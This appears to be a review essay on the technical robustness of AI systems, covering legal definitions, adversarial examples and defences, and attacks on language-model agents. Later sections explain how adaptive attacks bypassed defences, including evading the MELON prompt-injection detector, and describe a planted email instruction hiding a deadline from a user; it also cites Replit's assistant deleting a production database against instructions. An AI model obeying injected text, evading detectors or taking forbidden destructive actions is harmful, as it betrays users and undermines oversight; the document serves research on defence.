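# Adversarial attacks and continual learning as threats to the technical robustness of deployed AI systems

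## What technical robustness means for a deployed AI system

Technical robustness is the ability of an AI system to keep behaving acceptably when one of its parts fails, it meets inputs its developers did not expect, or someone attacks it. *Robustness and Cybersecurity in the EU Artificial Intelligence Act* (Nolte, Rateike and Finck, 2025) traces the phrase in European law to the 2019 Ethics Guidelines for Trustworthy AI, written by an expert group that the European Commission appointed. Robustness is hard to achieve in systems that learn from data for two main reasons. First, an attacker can often defeat such a system by altering an input in ways that a person would hardly notice, which researchers call an adversarial attack. Second, some systems keep learning after release (continual learning), so the system in use next month may differ from the one that was tested and approved.

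### How a model gets its behaviour

A model is a mathematical function that takes an input x, such as the pixel values of a photograph, and returns an output f(x; θ). Here θ stands for the model's parameters, the numbers that determine what the function computes. Large models have billions of parameters, and nobody sets them by hand. Berghoff, Neu and von Twickel (2020), in *Vulnerabilities of Connectionist AI Applications*, describe the usual procedure for training and testing a model from the standpoint of Germany's Federal Office for Information Security. A developer chooses an untrained model, training data and a learning algorithm, which then adjusts the parameters over many rounds, with performance checks in between. Once performance is good enough, the developer measures it again on test data, which must be independent of the training data.

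The adjustment needs a measure of error. The loss, L(θ; x, y), is a number that is large when the model's output for x lies far from the correct answer y, and small when it lies close. The gradient of the loss gives, for each parameter, the rate at which the loss would rise if that parameter rose a little. Training moves every parameter a short way in the opposite direction:

θ(new) = θ(old) − λ × (gradient of L with respect to θ)

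Here λ is a small step size, and in practice the algorithm averages the gradient over a batch of examples before each step. After many steps, the loss on the training data is low. The rule does not specify what the model should do with inputs unlike its training examples, so its behaviour on such inputs is a by-product of fitting the training data.

Many of the models in robustness research are classifiers, which compute a score for each class an input could belong to and return the class with the highest score. The margin is how far the winning score lies above the score at which the answer would change. If a mail filter marks a message as spam whenever the spam score exceeds 0.5, and a message scores 0.7, the margin is 0.2. The margin alone does not determine how much of the message a spammer would have to rewrite, because a tiny edit can erase even a large margin if the score is very sensitive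 to changes in the input.

### What can move, and what moves it

A model's output depends on its input x and its parameters θ, and a problem with either can cause bad behaviour. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026), a book-length theory of deep learning, classifies attacks on this basis. In evasion, the adversary leaves the trained classifier unchanged and searches for a harmful input close to an ordinary one. In poisoning, the adversary tampers with the training data and so alters the parameters. A defence against evasion may do nothing against poisoning. For example, training on adversarial examples can make a classifier more robust to small changes in individual inputs without removing a backdoor, which is a response to a trigger that an attacker planted in the training data.

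*Trustworthy AI Must Account for Interactions* (2025) describes an evasion attack as a search, among all inputs within a distance ε of the original, for the one that makes the loss largest. The attacker changes the input x to raise the same loss that training lowers by adjusting the model's parameters θ. The distance ε is the perturbation budget, the largest change the attacker is assumed to be able to make.

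The three sources of failure are attackers, faults and unexpected inputs. Faults are breakdowns in the system's own parts, such as a software tool that times out, or a conversion to cheaper hardware that rounds the parameters too coarsely. Unexpected inputs arise when the world differs from the training data without anyone intending harm. *Sustainability of Open-Source Machine Learning Robustness Assessment Tools* (2026) gives sensor noise, image compression, lighting, weather and gradual drift as examples, and Nolte and colleagues add a hospital's X-ray machine upgrade that changes how every image looks. Such shifts can also alter the parameters if the system keeps learning from new data. In a feedback loop, for example, a film recommender influences its users' tastes, and those changed tastes then appear in its later data.

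An attacker differs from the other two sources mostly in deliberately searching for inputs that cause failure. If one in ten million small changes to a photograph makes a classifier fail, random noise will almost never produce that change, but an attacker who can follow the gradient may find it in a few steps. A low failure rate under natural disturbance is therefore weak evidence that a system is safe under attack.

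### Robustness, accuracy, reliability, security and alignment

Accuracy measures average success on familiar data, so a classifier can have excellent accuracy on its test set and still change its answer under a very small perturbation. A classifier can also be robust without being accurate. Cullen, Montague and colleagues (2025), in *Position*, consider one that returns the same class, with the same confidence, for every possible input. No perturbation can change its output, but it is useless. A common measure of robustness, which divides accuracy under disturbance by accuracy without it, can also favour a less accurate model. A model that falls from 90% to 72% scores 0.8, while one that is right half the time in both conditions scores a perfect 1. The ratio should therefore be reported with the plain accuracy figure.

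A reliable item performs as required "for a given time interval, under given conditions", whereas a robust system can "maintain its level of performance under a variety of circumstances". NIST's *AI Risks and Trustworthiness* (2023), part of the US standards institute's risk framework, takes both definitions from an international standard. The distinction is harder to apply when an agent, a model that carries out tasks with software tools, attempts the same task several times and succeeds only sometimes. In *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability*, Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) ran 15 models five times on each task, with deliberate randomness switched off where the provider allowed it. They found that agents able to solve a task often failed to solve it consistently. The conditions had not changed between runs, so this is a failure of reliability and provides little evidence about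 robustness. If the same agent handles "cancel my subscription" but fails on "end my plan", the conditions have changed, and its robustness is in question.

Rabanser and colleagues score an agent's consistency on a task as (2p − 1)², where p is the share of successful runs. Three successes in five runs give a score of 0.04. Five successes and no successes both give 1, because the score measures whether outcomes are the same across runs, not whether they are successful. Across models released over 24 months, they found that reliability improved only a little while accuracy climbed. They tested the models on two benchmarks, with a single software wrapper on each, so the size of the gap may well differ elsewhere. They count robustness as one dimension of reliability. An international quality standard also does so, according to *Companies developing compliance with requirements* (2025), a non-binding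 guide from Spain's AI supervisor, AESIA.

Security protects confidentiality, integrity and availability. A thief who copies a medical model's parameters breaches its security but leaves its robustness intact, because the model's diagnoses do not change. Where security and robustness overlap, they can be hard to separate. Berghoff and colleagues give the example of a backdoor that makes a poisoned classifier label a stop sign with a yellow sticky note as a speed limit of 100. An unpoisoned classifier might conceivably make the same mistake with a note left there by chance. The image and the wrong answer would be identical, so an investigator would need the history of the training data to tell an attack from an accident.

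Alignment is the match between what a system pursues and what its users or developers intend. Rabanser and colleagues warn that an agent can be consistent, robust and well calibrated (its stated confidence matches its success rate) while pursuing the wrong goal. For example, a complaints agent might learn to close cases quickly and close all of them unresolved. If it does so regardless of wording, tool failures or attempts to manipulate it, it is highly robust, which makes the harm harder to interrupt.

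Real incidents seldom fit so neatly into one category. Replit's AI assistant deleted a production database despite instructions not to, and Rabanser and colleagues cite this as an example of unreliability. But a single event can't show whether the problem was reliability or alignment. It would naturally count as a reliability problem if the assistant deleted the database in one rerun out of two hundred, but would look more like an alignment problem if it did so whenever deletion made the task easier.

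### What a test result covers

A test runs f(x; θ) on a finite sample of inputs and counts the correct answers. A result of "98% correct on 10,000 images" therefore applies to one set of parameters and to images like those in the sample. The hospital's new X-ray machine produces images outside the range that the test covered. A single training step changes θ, which strictly speaking creates a function that nobody has tested. Small steps usually produce a model that behaves much like its predecessor, so the old result remains a reasonable guide for a while, although it no longer measures the model in use.

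Pan, Hong and Xie (2026), in *Reliability Engineering for AI Systems*, build this limit into their requirements for a reliability claim. The claim must define failure, specify an operating envelope (the users, inputs, tools and hostile conditions for which it holds) and supply documented evidence. The evidence remains valid only while those conditions stay materially the same. When a prompt, model, tool or workflow changes, they want engineers to record the change and retest whatever it affects. AESIA likewise asks providers to add new evaluation results to their documentation after each retraining. On a strict reading of this rule, each test report for a system that learns every night would be valid for only one day.

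### The model and the deployed system

A deployed system is the model and everything it runs with, including preprocessing, hardware, memory, tools, filters and the procedures people follow when working with it. Pan and colleagues give the example of a maintenance assistant that retrieves an outdated procedure. The language model presents the procedure as current, the technician accepts it, and the repair goes wrong, although no single component appears to have failed. A robustness test of the language model alone would probably have missed this problem.

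The rest of the system can also make up for a weak model. A car that compares its reading of a road sign with a stored map, and slows down when the two disagree, could tolerate errors by its classifier. This matters for regulation because, as Nolte and colleagues point out, the AI Act sets its robustness requirements for whole systems, whereas machine-learning researchers mostly develop and test solutions for models. Nolte and colleagues read the Act as calling for each component to be assessed and the results combined, and they leave the method of combination to future technical standards.

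### Two kinds of certificate

The word "certified" has two unrelated meanings in this field. A robustness certificate is a mathematical proof about a fixed model. The most common kind gives a radius r around an input x and establishes that f(x′; θ) returns the same class as f(x; θ) for every x′ within distance r, either with certainty or with a stated probability. Cullen and colleagues stress that this proof bounds the distance to the nearest input that would change the class, but does not show that the class is correct or that x was free of tampering. An adversarial example can therefore be certified, as can every input to a useless classifier that always returns the same class. They argue that the word leads users to expect general security, and that a deployer who trusts it may neglect other protections.

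A conformity certificate is a document in which an assessment body or a provider states that a product meets legal or technical requirements. It may rest on tests, audits of procedure or compliance with a standard. Under the heading "Certification of model robustness", AESIA suggests that providers consider two licences and a foundation's seal. A provider could presumably obtain each of these without computing a radius for any input. A product might also meet none of its legal requirements even if its model has proven radii.

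### Robustness and cybersecurity in law and in research

Machine-learning researchers generally use "robustness" for both deliberate and accidental disturbances, and add "adversarial" or "non-adversarial" where the difference matters. Article 15 of the AI Act, which sets requirements for high-risk systems, instead places errors, faults and inconsistencies under "robustness" and deliberate attacks under "cybersecurity". Nolte and colleagues therefore match the Act's robustness to non-adversarial robustness in research, and its cybersecurity to adversarial robustness, but warn that both legal terms can cover more. American usage can be almost the opposite. *Adversarial Machine Learning* (Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues, 2025), a taxonomy of attacks that NIST published, uses "robustness" for the ability to withstand security and privacy attacks, and leaves ordinary inaccuracy out of scope.

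| Where the word appears | What "robustness" covers | Where deliberate attacks belong |
|---|---|---|
| EU ethics guidelines, 2019 | Dependable behaviour, including under attack | Technical robustness and safety |
| AI Act, Article 15 | Errors, faults, inconsistencies | Cybersecurity |
| Machine-learning research, in the account of Nolte and colleagues | Accidental and deliberate disturbances | Adversarial robustness |
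| NIST risk framework | Performance across varied circumstances | Mainly security and resilience |
| Vassilev and colleagues | Resistance to security and privacy attacks | Robustness |
| Rabanser and colleagues | Stability under natural variation and faults | Out of scope |

The AI Act is itself inconsistent. Recital 27, in its preamble, still includes resistance to attack under "technical robustness", which Nolte and colleagues think is probably left over from the 2019 guidelines. A second conflict matters more in practice. The EU's older Cybersecurity Act defines cybersecurity broadly enough to include accidental causes as well as deliberate ones. Under Article 42(2) of the AI Act, a certificate issued under that older law counts towards the cybersecurity requirement of Article 15, to the extent that the certificate covers it. A provider may therefore meet the AI Act's requirement with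 a certificate based on a different definition of cybersecurity.

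## Why small deliberate changes to an input can defeat a trained model

An adversarial example is an input that someone has altered to make a model give a wrong or forbidden output. Crawford, Khanna and colleagues (2026), in *Adversarial Samples Are Not Created Equal*, trained an ordinary classifier that labelled 94.1% of its test photographs correctly. When an attack could change each colour value by up to 8/255 of its range, accuracy fell to 0.7%.

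### The attack as a maximisation problem

For an input x with correct answer y, the attacker looks for the change δ that solves

maximise L(θ; x + δ, y) subject to ‖δ‖ ≤ ε

Here L is the loss, ‖δ‖ is the size of the change and ε is the perturbation budget. The altered input x + δ is an adversarial example if the model's answer for it is no longer y. The attacker's goal is to change the answer, and the loss is a useful guide because it usually rises smoothly before the answer changes. To get a particular wrong answer, the attacker can instead minimise the loss for that answer.

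The budget is part of the threat model, which states what an attacker wants, knows and can change. Researchers mostly measure the budget with one of two norms. The maximum norm is the largest change to any single feature, and the Euclidean norm is the square root of the sum of the squared changes. Each image in CIFAR-10, a standard collection of small colour photographs, consists of 3,072 numbers between 0 and 1. Changing every number by 8/255 gives a maximum norm of about 0.031 and a Euclidean norm of about 1.74. The usual Euclidean budget for these images is 0.5, which allows a change of only about 0.009 per number if the attacker spreads it evenly. Neither norm measures how different two images look to a person. Moving a photograph sideways by one pixel can be a large change in both norms, although the picture looks the same.

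*Solving adversarial examples requires solving exponential misalignment* (Salvatore, Fort and Ganguli, 2026) defines a model's robust accuracy as the share of test images that it classifies correctly under every change within the budget. Nobody can try every change, so researchers run several strong attacks and count the images that the model still classifies correctly under all of them. The measured figure is an upper bound on the true one, because a better attack might succeed where these failed. Many published defences looked strong until someone attacked them more cleverly.

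### A classifier with 1,000 features

A small linear classifier shows how tiny changes can have a large effect. It takes 1,000 features, each +1 or −1, multiplies each by a weight of 0.1 or −0.1, and adds up the results. It answers "yes" if the total is above zero. For one particular input, 510 features favour "yes" and 490 oppose it:

score = 0.1 × 510 − 0.1 × 490 = 2

The answer would change at zero, so the margin is 2.

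Suppose noise moves every feature up or down by 0.03 at random. Each movement raises or lowers the score by 0.003, and most of these shifts cancel out. The total shift has a standard deviation of 0.003 × √1000, or about 0.095. It would have to be 21 standard deviations from its average to flip the answer, which in practice never happens.

An attacker with the same limit of 0.03 per feature lowers every feature that has a positive weight and raises every feature that has a negative one. Each change now lowers the score by 0.003, so all 1,000 together lower it by 3, from 2 to −1, and the answer becomes "no". Changing each feature this way by anything more than 0.02 would have been enough.

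In general, the largest shift in the score that an attacker can cause within a maximum-norm budget is ε × ‖w‖₁, where ‖w‖₁ is the sum of the absolute values of the weights (100 in the example). With n features of similar weight, the shift from chosen changes grows in proportion to n, while the typical shift from random changes grows only in proportion to √n. Inputs with many features are therefore more exposed to attack than to noise. But having many features is not enough to make a model fragile. If all 1,000 features counted towards "yes", the score would be 100 and a loss of 3 would not change the answer. The example is fragile because the evidence for and against "yes" almost cancels out, leaving a margin that is small relative to the total weight.

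### From one gradient step to many

The attacker of a linear classifier can read the best direction from the signs of the weights. A neural network has no single weight for each input feature, but the gradient of the loss, computed for the input features instead of the parameters, can take its place. Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014), in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*, used it to build the fast gradient sign method, which takes one step:

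δ = ε × sign(gradient of L with respect to x)

Every feature moves by the full budget, in whichever direction raises the loss. This is the most damaging change within a maximum-norm budget for a linear classifier with two classes, but only an approximation of it for a neural network, because the gradient changes as the input moves.

Projected gradient descent deals with this by taking many smaller steps. The attacker starts from a random change within the budget, computes the gradient, moves each feature a short distance, and then computes the gradient again at the new point:

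δ(new) = project[δ(old) + α × sign(gradient of L at x + δ(old))]

Here α is the step size. Under the maximum norm, "project" means moving any feature that has changed by more than ε back to that limit. The method is called "descent" because increasing the loss is the same as decreasing the negative loss. AutoAttack, now the standard test for image classifiers, combines four attacks, including modified versions of projected gradient descent.

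### Accumulated linear effects

Researchers agree on how these attacks work, but not on why trained networks have so many adversarial examples. Goodfellow and colleagues argue that networks fail for the same reason as the linear classifier above. Digital photographs often discard differences smaller than 1/255, so a classifier should ignore changes that small. But in a weighted sum over many features, such changes can add up. Goodfellow and colleagues argue that networks behave much like weighted sums because engineers choose nearly linear components that are easy to train.

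If Goodfellow and colleagues are right, a single step along the gradient should be enough to fool a network. They tested this on handwritten digits from the MNIST dataset, changing each pixel by up to 0.25 on a scale from 0 to 1. People can still read digits altered by that much. Their network misclassified 89.4% of the altered digits, with an average confidence of 97.6%. The error rate of a linear model that told 3s from 7s rose from 1.6% to 99%.

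*Computing Linear Restrictions of Neural Networks* (2019) challenges the premise that networks are nearly linear. Many networks compute a function made of flat pieces with different slopes. If the linear account were exactly right, an image and its adversarial version would lie on the same piece. The paper reports that they lie on different pieces, and that the function is significantly more non-linear in the direction of the attack than in a random direction. It presents these results as a refutation of the linear account. That conclusion is probably too strong, since a score can fall steadily across many pieces with somewhat different slopes, but the results do rule out the literal version of the account. The linear account also doesn't explain why training gives weight to so many tiny effects.

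### Predictive but fragile features

Ilyas, Santurkar and colleagues (2019) argue in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features* that small changes can defeat a model because training for accuracy rewards any pattern that helps predict the answer, even if people cannot see the pattern or a small change destroys it. They call a feature f useful if the average of y × f(x) is above zero, where x is the input and y is +1 or −1 depending on the correct class. The feature is robustly useful if the average stays above zero after an attacker makes the most damaging change to x within a set limit.

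The features of the linear classifier can be useful without being robust. Suppose the correct label y and each feature f(x) are either +1 or −1, and each feature matches the label 51% of the time. The average of y × f(x) is then 0.51 − 0.49 = 0.02, so every feature helps a little. If an attacker shifts each feature by 0.03 toward the wrong label, the average falls to −0.01, and every feature slightly favors the wrong label on average. Training on unaltered data does not penalize the use of such features.

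Ilyas and colleagues tested the idea with a training set that looked mislabelled. They took a photograph of a dog, for example, added a small perturbation that made a standard classifier answer "cat", and labelled the result "cat". They then trained a new classifier on these images alone and tested it on ordinary, correctly labelled photographs. It classified 63.3% of them correctly when the new training labels had been chosen at random, and 43.7% when a fixed rule had changed each class to another, such as dog to cat. Guessing among the ten classes would give 10%.

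The lower figure is arguably the better evidence, because under the fixed rule the visible content of the training images was consistently paired with the wrong class. The classifier can only have classified real cats correctly by learning something from the perturbations. Crawford and colleagues repeated both versions and got 62.0% and 33.4%.

Crawford and colleagues also found adversarial examples that the feature account does not explain. For each classifier they attacked, they trained four more copies from different random starting points. If an attack alters a pattern that predicts the class, it should affect the copies too. With a budget of 3/255, about 40% of successful attacks barely affected the copies, moving their outputs by less than a tenth of the usual difference between real images of the two classes. The researchers call these cases adversarial bugs, meaning flaws specific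 to one set of parameters. Training on attacks designed not to affect the copies gave 11.3% and 7.8% accuracy on real photographs, about what guessing would give. At the usual budget of 8/255, however, only 0.2% of successful attacks on an ordinary model had so little effect on the copies. The feature account therefore seems to fit most attacks at that budget, and fewer at small ones. Ilyas and colleagues had allowed for other causes of adversarial examples.

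Researchers also disagree about what the fragile features are. *Adversarial Perturbations Are Not So Weird* (2021) proposes that many of them are small visible parts of things, such as a dog's nose or a cat's whiskers. *Adversarial Examples Are Not Real Features* (2023) questions whether fragile features are generally useful, because if they were, a model should be able to learn good general-purpose representations from them alone.

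### High-dimensional geometry

Salvatore and colleagues studied the shape of the region of inputs that a network confidently assigns to one class. They started from random noise, changed it until the network was at least 90% confident that it was, for example, a cat, and repeated this many times. For an ordinary CIFAR-10 network, the resulting images varied in about 3,060 of the 3,072 directions, whereas real photographs of one class varied in only 10 to 20. They argue that if the "cat" region extends in almost every direction, it must pass close to any photograph of a dog, so a small change to the photograph will move it into that region.

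They found, as they expected, that networks with higher robust accuracy had regions of lower dimension, though even the most robust of the 18 networks had regions of about 250 dimensions. This is a correlation, and adversarial training might lower the dimension and raise robustness independently. The 90% threshold may also exaggerate the difference. Salvatore and colleagues note that robust networks typically assign only 60% to 70% confidence to photographs they classify correctly, so the images that reach the threshold are less typical for these networks than for ordinary ones.

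Their simplified model also gives too little support for the inference that a high-dimensional region is very close to an input. In that model the region is an ellipsoid, and its squared distance from a random point falls from about 500 to about 50 as its dimension rises. A squared distance of 50 is a distance of about 7, but no change within the 8/255 budget is longer than 1.74, so the model shows the right trend but at the wrong scale. The distances they measured in real networks do fall towards zero, which is better evidence. Even so, geometry alone would not predict that a classifier could learn to recognize real cats from perturbed images of dogs.

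### Too little data

Another possible explanation is that training sets are too small. To be robust, a classifier must be right not only about typical inputs but also about every point in a neighbourhood around each of them. This is harder to learn than accuracy on typical inputs alone, and plausibly takes many more examples than standard collections contain. The leading methods rely on enormous amounts of extra data, which fits this explanation. CIFAR-10 has 50,000 training photographs, but in *Adversarial Robustness Limits via Scaling-Law and Human-Alignment Studies*, Bartoldson, Diffenderfer and colleagues (2024) trained their best model on 500 million samples, mostly synthetic images. They found that both more images and better ones improved robustness.

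But the same study suggests that data alone won't close the gap. Bartoldson and colleagues fitted curves to results from models of many sizes and extrapolated them to an unlimited supply of perfect images, where robust accuracy levelled off near 90%. Ilyas and colleagues found that the fragile features in their experiment also worked on new photographs, so these features can't simply be accidents of a small sample.

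### Features that share neurons

Some recent work starts from superposition, the idea that a network represents more features than it has neurons. Each feature corresponds to a direction in the space of neuron activations. A space with n dimensions has room for only n directions at right angles, so any further features must overlap with existing ones. Activating one feature then slightly activates others. This does little harm on ordinary inputs, where few features are active at once. Gorton and Lewis (2025), in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Superposition*, argue that an attacker can slightly change many overlapping features so that their small effects on one target feature add up. The arithmetic resembles the linear example, but the sum is over features inside the network instead of pixels.

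One study used small artificial networks that squeezed 100 features into 20 neurons. When the features were made rarer in the data, the networks packed more of them together and became more vulnerable. Adversarial training, which teaches a model on attacked inputs, reduced this packing, known as superposition. In *Adversarial Vulnerability from Interference Between Features in Superposition*, Stevinson, Prieto and colleagues (2025) likewise found that superposition was enough to create vulnerability in synthetic settings. Projected gradient descent found attacks that closely matched those they had predicted from the overlaps between features.

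There is less evidence from real networks. In ResNet18, a standard image network, Gorton and Lewis found that a strong attack activated 2.8 times as many features in the last group of layers as clean images did. They could not directly change the amount of superposition to test its effect on robustness, and they accept that there may be other causes. A review, *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (2026), notes that a formula for an attack does not by itself establish superposition as the source of the vulnerability. The attack also works on the linear classifier, which has no hidden neurons for features to share, and this counts against superposition as the main cause.

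Several of these explanations could be true together. Accumulation explains how small changes become large ones, and the fact that weak features help prediction explains why training gives them weight. The case for geometry or superposition as the deeper cause is weaker so far, mainly because nobody has changed either directly in a full-sized network and measured the effect on robustness.

### Why attacks transfer between models

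An adversarial example built for one model often fools another, even when the two have different designs or were trained on different samples of data. An attacker who can't inspect a company's model may therefore be able to train a substitute, build adversarial examples against it, and use them on the original.

Whether an attack transfers from one model to another depends on how similar the models are. Suppose a second linear classifier also gives the earlier input a score of 2, but 100 of its 1,000 weights have the opposite sign from those in the first. The attack built for the first classifier moves the second one's score by 0.003 × (900 − 100) = 2.4, which is enough to change the classification. With 200 opposite signs, the shift is only 1.8, and the classification stays the same.

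Ilyas and colleagues attribute this similarity to the data, since two models that learn the same task will probably pick up many of the same fragile features. To test this, they built the mislabelled training set with one network, ResNet-50, and trained five other designs on it. The designs that learned most from the perturbations were also the ones that attacks on ResNet-50 fooled most often. Stevinson and colleagues offer a compatible explanation, in which models trained on similar data pack their features together in similar ways. The adversarial bugs that Crawford and colleagues identified are the exception, because they depend on the details of one model's parameters and do not carry over even to another model with the same design and training data.

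### Adversarial training

The most widely studied defence is to train the model on attacks against itself. Developers replace the usual objective with a nested one:

minimise over θ the average of [maximum of L(θ; x + δ, y) over all ‖δ‖ ≤ ε]

For each batch of training examples, the developer runs an attack on the current model and then adjusts the parameters to lower the loss on the attacked inputs. Bartoldson and colleagues put the computation required at about nine times that of an ordinary training step when the attack takes ten steps.

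Training on random noise protects a model much less than training on attacked images. When Goodfellow and colleagues trained a digit classifier on a mixture of clean and attacked images, its error rate under the one-step attack fell from 89.4% to 17.9%. When they instead added random noise of the same maximum size, the error rate stayed between 86% and 90%. The linear example suggests that this is because random changes hardly move the score, so a model learns little from them.

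For a linear classifier, training on worst-case inputs amounts to subtracting ε × ‖w‖₁ from the margin of every example. In the example this gives 2 − 3 = −1, so training would treat the input as an error to correct. Shrinking all the weights by the same factor would not correct it, because the margin and the penalty would shrink by that factor too. Training has to move weight towards features that predict the answer strongly enough to outweigh the attack's effect.

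This tends to reduce accuracy on clean inputs. If each of the 1,000 features again agrees with the correct answer 51% of the time, independently of the others, the classifier is right about 74% of the time on clean inputs and about 38% under attack. Suppose there is also a feature that agrees 70% of the time. A classifier that used only this feature would be right 70% of the time in both conditions, since a change of 0.03 can't turn +1 into −1. That is 32 points better than the first classifier under attack, but 4 points worse on clean inputs. This loss can sometimes be avoided. Ilyas and colleagues describe a simple data set on which ordinary training gives an accurate but fragile classifier, while adversarial training gives one that is perfectly accurate and perfectly robust. In Crawford and colleagues' experiments on real photographs, however, adversarial training raised accuracy under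 attack from 0.7% to 61.6% but lowered it on clean images from 94.1% to 87.8%.

### Benchmark results and the cost in accuracy

RobustBench is a public leaderboard that scores image classifiers with AutoAttack. *VanillaBench* (Bunzel, 2026) compared all 186 robust models on the leaderboard with ordinary classifiers for the same tasks. The table gives the most robust model in each category. CIFAR-100 has 100 classes of small images, and ImageNet has 1,000 classes of larger ones.

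| Benchmark and budget | Best accuracy under attack | Same model, clean images | Best ordinary model, clean images |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, maximum norm 8/255 | 75.28% | 93.6% | 99.5% |
| CIFAR-10, Euclidean norm 0.5 | 87.28% | 95.51% | 99.5% |
| CIFAR-100, maximum norm 8/255 | 44.78% | 75.13% | 96.08% |
| ImageNet, maximum norm 4/255 | 62.12% | 78.80% | 91.0% |

The last two columns overstate the accuracy lost to robustness, because the best ordinary models often differ in design from the robust ones. When Bunzel compared robust models with ordinary ones of the same or a similar design, the average loss ranged from 3.5 points on CIFAR-10 with the Euclidean budget to 17.5 points on CIFAR-100. These averages are approximate, because about half of the comparisons used a related design when nobody had published a figure for the exact one.

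Progress on these benchmarks has been slow. All four leading models use the same technique from 2024, and no newer model appeared on the leaderboard when Bunzel analysed it in July 2026. Research has continued, however. *Improving Adversarial Robustness via Activation Amplification and Attenuation* (2026) describes an add-on that raised a small adversarially trained network's accuracy on CIFAR-10 under a combination of attacks by 4.99 points, but again modestly reduced its accuracy on clean images.

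Bartoldson and colleagues' 2024 study helps explain the slowdown. Their best model reached 73.71% on CIFAR-10, up from a previous record of about 71%, and the current record is less than two points above theirs. They estimated that matching human performance with the methods of the time would take about 10³⁰ computing operations, or roughly 3,000 years on 25,000 of the best chips then available.

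They also asked whether 100% was a sensible goal. Three members of the team and GPT-4, a language model that can classify images, examined the 2,629 attacked images that had fooled the best model. They judged that 727 of these no longer clearly showed the original object, and some clearly showed a different one. If people would get all the other test images right, average human accuracy on the attacked set would be about 90%, close to the ceiling predicted from the fitted curves. Three colleagues are a very small sample, and the attacks were aimed at the model, not at people. Still, the benchmark is flawed, because a change of 8/255 per colour value can sometimes alter what a picture shows, and the scoring then counts a reasonable answer as a mistake. Without the 727 doubtful images, the model's score rises from 73.71% to 79.49%, so most of its failures remain.

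## Why tested defences fail against attackers who adapt, and whether a complete defence is possible

Developers usually test a defence by running known attacks against it and counting how many succeed. A low count is weak evidence of robustness, because the developers already knew about those attacks when they chose the defence. A real attacker knows the defence and can design an attack specifically for it, which researchers call an adaptive attack.

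A test of a defence reports the fraction of the tested attacks that defeat it. An attacker needs only one attack that works, and can try any that the threat model allows, including attacks that weren't tested.

The linear classifier from the previous section shows how the average can mislead. Its score for the example input is 2, and an attacker who moves each of the 1,000 features by 0.03 in the worst direction lowers the score to −1. Suppose the developer retrains the classifier, and 200 weights change sign while the input's score stays at 2. As in the earlier example of transfer between models, the stored attack now lowers the score by only 1.8 and fails, so the developer records a success. But an attacker who reads the signs of the new weights can lower the score by 3 again, so the retrained classifier is as fragile as the old one for this input.

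### Image defences that hid the gradient

*Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security* (Athalye, Carlini and Wagner, 2018) examined nine defences for image classifiers, all from papers accepted that year by ICLR, a leading machine-learning conference. Each paper argued that its defence held against an attacker with full access to the model, but none offered a mathematical proof. Seven of the defences relied on obfuscated gradients, meaning they made the attacker's gradient useless but left the model fragile.

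Suppose the linear classifier rounded its score to +1 or −1 before returning it. A tiny change to the input would not change the output, so the gradient would be zero and projected gradient descent could not find a direction to move in. A tester would report that the attack had failed. But the change that lowers the score before rounding from 2 to −1 would still flip the answer, and an attacker could find it by ignoring the rounding step when computing the gradient.

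Athalye and colleagues used a general version of this trick on defences with steps that have no usable gradient. They ran the input through the real defence but computed the gradient through a smooth approximation of it. For defences that transformed the image at random, they averaged the gradient over many random transformations. When a long chain of computation made the gradient vanish or explode, they rewrote the problem in different variables to avoid the chain.

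The attacks stayed within the limits that each defence's paper had set for the attacker, and reduced six of the seven defences to between 0% and 9% accuracy. The seventh, for handwritten digits, kept 55%. Adversarial training, which did not obfuscate gradients, kept 47% on CIFAR-10.

The study also lists signs that a test is faulty: a one-step attack does better than a many-step attack, random search finds adversarial examples that gradient-based attacks miss, or an attack that may change the image without limit still fails on some images. Passing these checks doesn't show that a defence works. The defender would have to show that no attack can succeed, since one successful attack is enough to refute the defence.

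### From pixels to text and agents

An attack on a photograph can change the image only up to a set limit, ε. An attacker who writes to a language model can usually write anything, and there is no accepted measure of how much two requests differ in meaning. Threat models for text therefore specify which part of the input the attacker controls, how many attempts the attacker gets, and what counts as success.

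In a jailbreak, the user attacks the model to get an output that the developer has forbidden. In an indirect prompt injection, a third party attacks the user by planting instructions in an email, web page or file, which the model follows while working for the user. *How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (Dziemian, Lin and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of an assistant that checks a user's mail for urgent messages. A planted instruction makes the assistant mark an important deadline email as read and leave it out of the summary, so the user sees nothing wrong.

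Prompt injection is possible because a language model receives the developer's instructions, the user's request and any retrieved documents as a single stream of text. *Adaptive Evaluation of Out-of-Band Defenses Against Prompt Injection in LLM Agents* (Narisetty, Kore and colleagues, 2026) compares this with SQL injection, in which attackers typed database commands into web forms. Engineers solved that problem by fixing the structure of the command before inserting the user's text, so that the database could not read the text as a command. This works because SQL has a formal grammar, which natural language lacks. The sentence "please forward this invoice to accounts" is an instruction if the user writes it, but only content if it appears in an email the user wants summarised.

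Developers train models to give some sources priority over others, typically the developer over the user and the user over retrieved text. The model learns this ranking from examples, so whether it treats text as instructions or data depends on its parameters. An attacker can therefore search for data that the model will treat as instructions.

### Twelve defences for language models

In *The Attacker Moves Second* (2025), Nasr, Carlini and colleagues repeated the 2018 exercise for language models. They attacked 12 published defences, most of which had reported attack success rates near zero, choosing a method they expected to suit each one. Every method repeatedly proposed candidate attacks, scored them against the defended model and used the best to propose more. Some methods used gradients to guide the search, some trained an attacking model by trial and error, and some used a language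 model to modify promising attacks. The researchers also ran a public competition with more than 500 participants.

| Approach | Defences | Success rate of adaptive attacks |
|---|---|---|
| Extra wording in the prompt | Spotlighting, Prompt Sandwiching, RPO | Above 95% for the first two, 98% for RPO |
| Training on known attacks | Circuit Breakers, StruQ, MetaSecAlign | 100%, 100% and 96% |
| A separate model that detects attacks | Protect AI, PromptGuard, Model Armor, PIGuard | Above 90% for the first three, 71% for PIGuard |
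| A check that the attacker is not meant to know about | Data Sentinel, MELON | Data Sentinel bypassed in every case, 95% for MELON |

Attackers can succeed more often when they know how a defence works. The defence MELON, for example, runs the agent a second time without the user's request and raises an alarm if the agent takes the same actions, since those actions must then have come from the retrieved text. An automated search without any information about MELON succeeded 76% of the time. When the search was given a description of the method, it found text that affected the agent only when the user's request was present, and its success rate rose to 95%.

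Nasr and colleagues compared the automated search with human participants on a subset of scenarios. The search succeeded in 69% of them, while the participants collectively succeeded in all of them.

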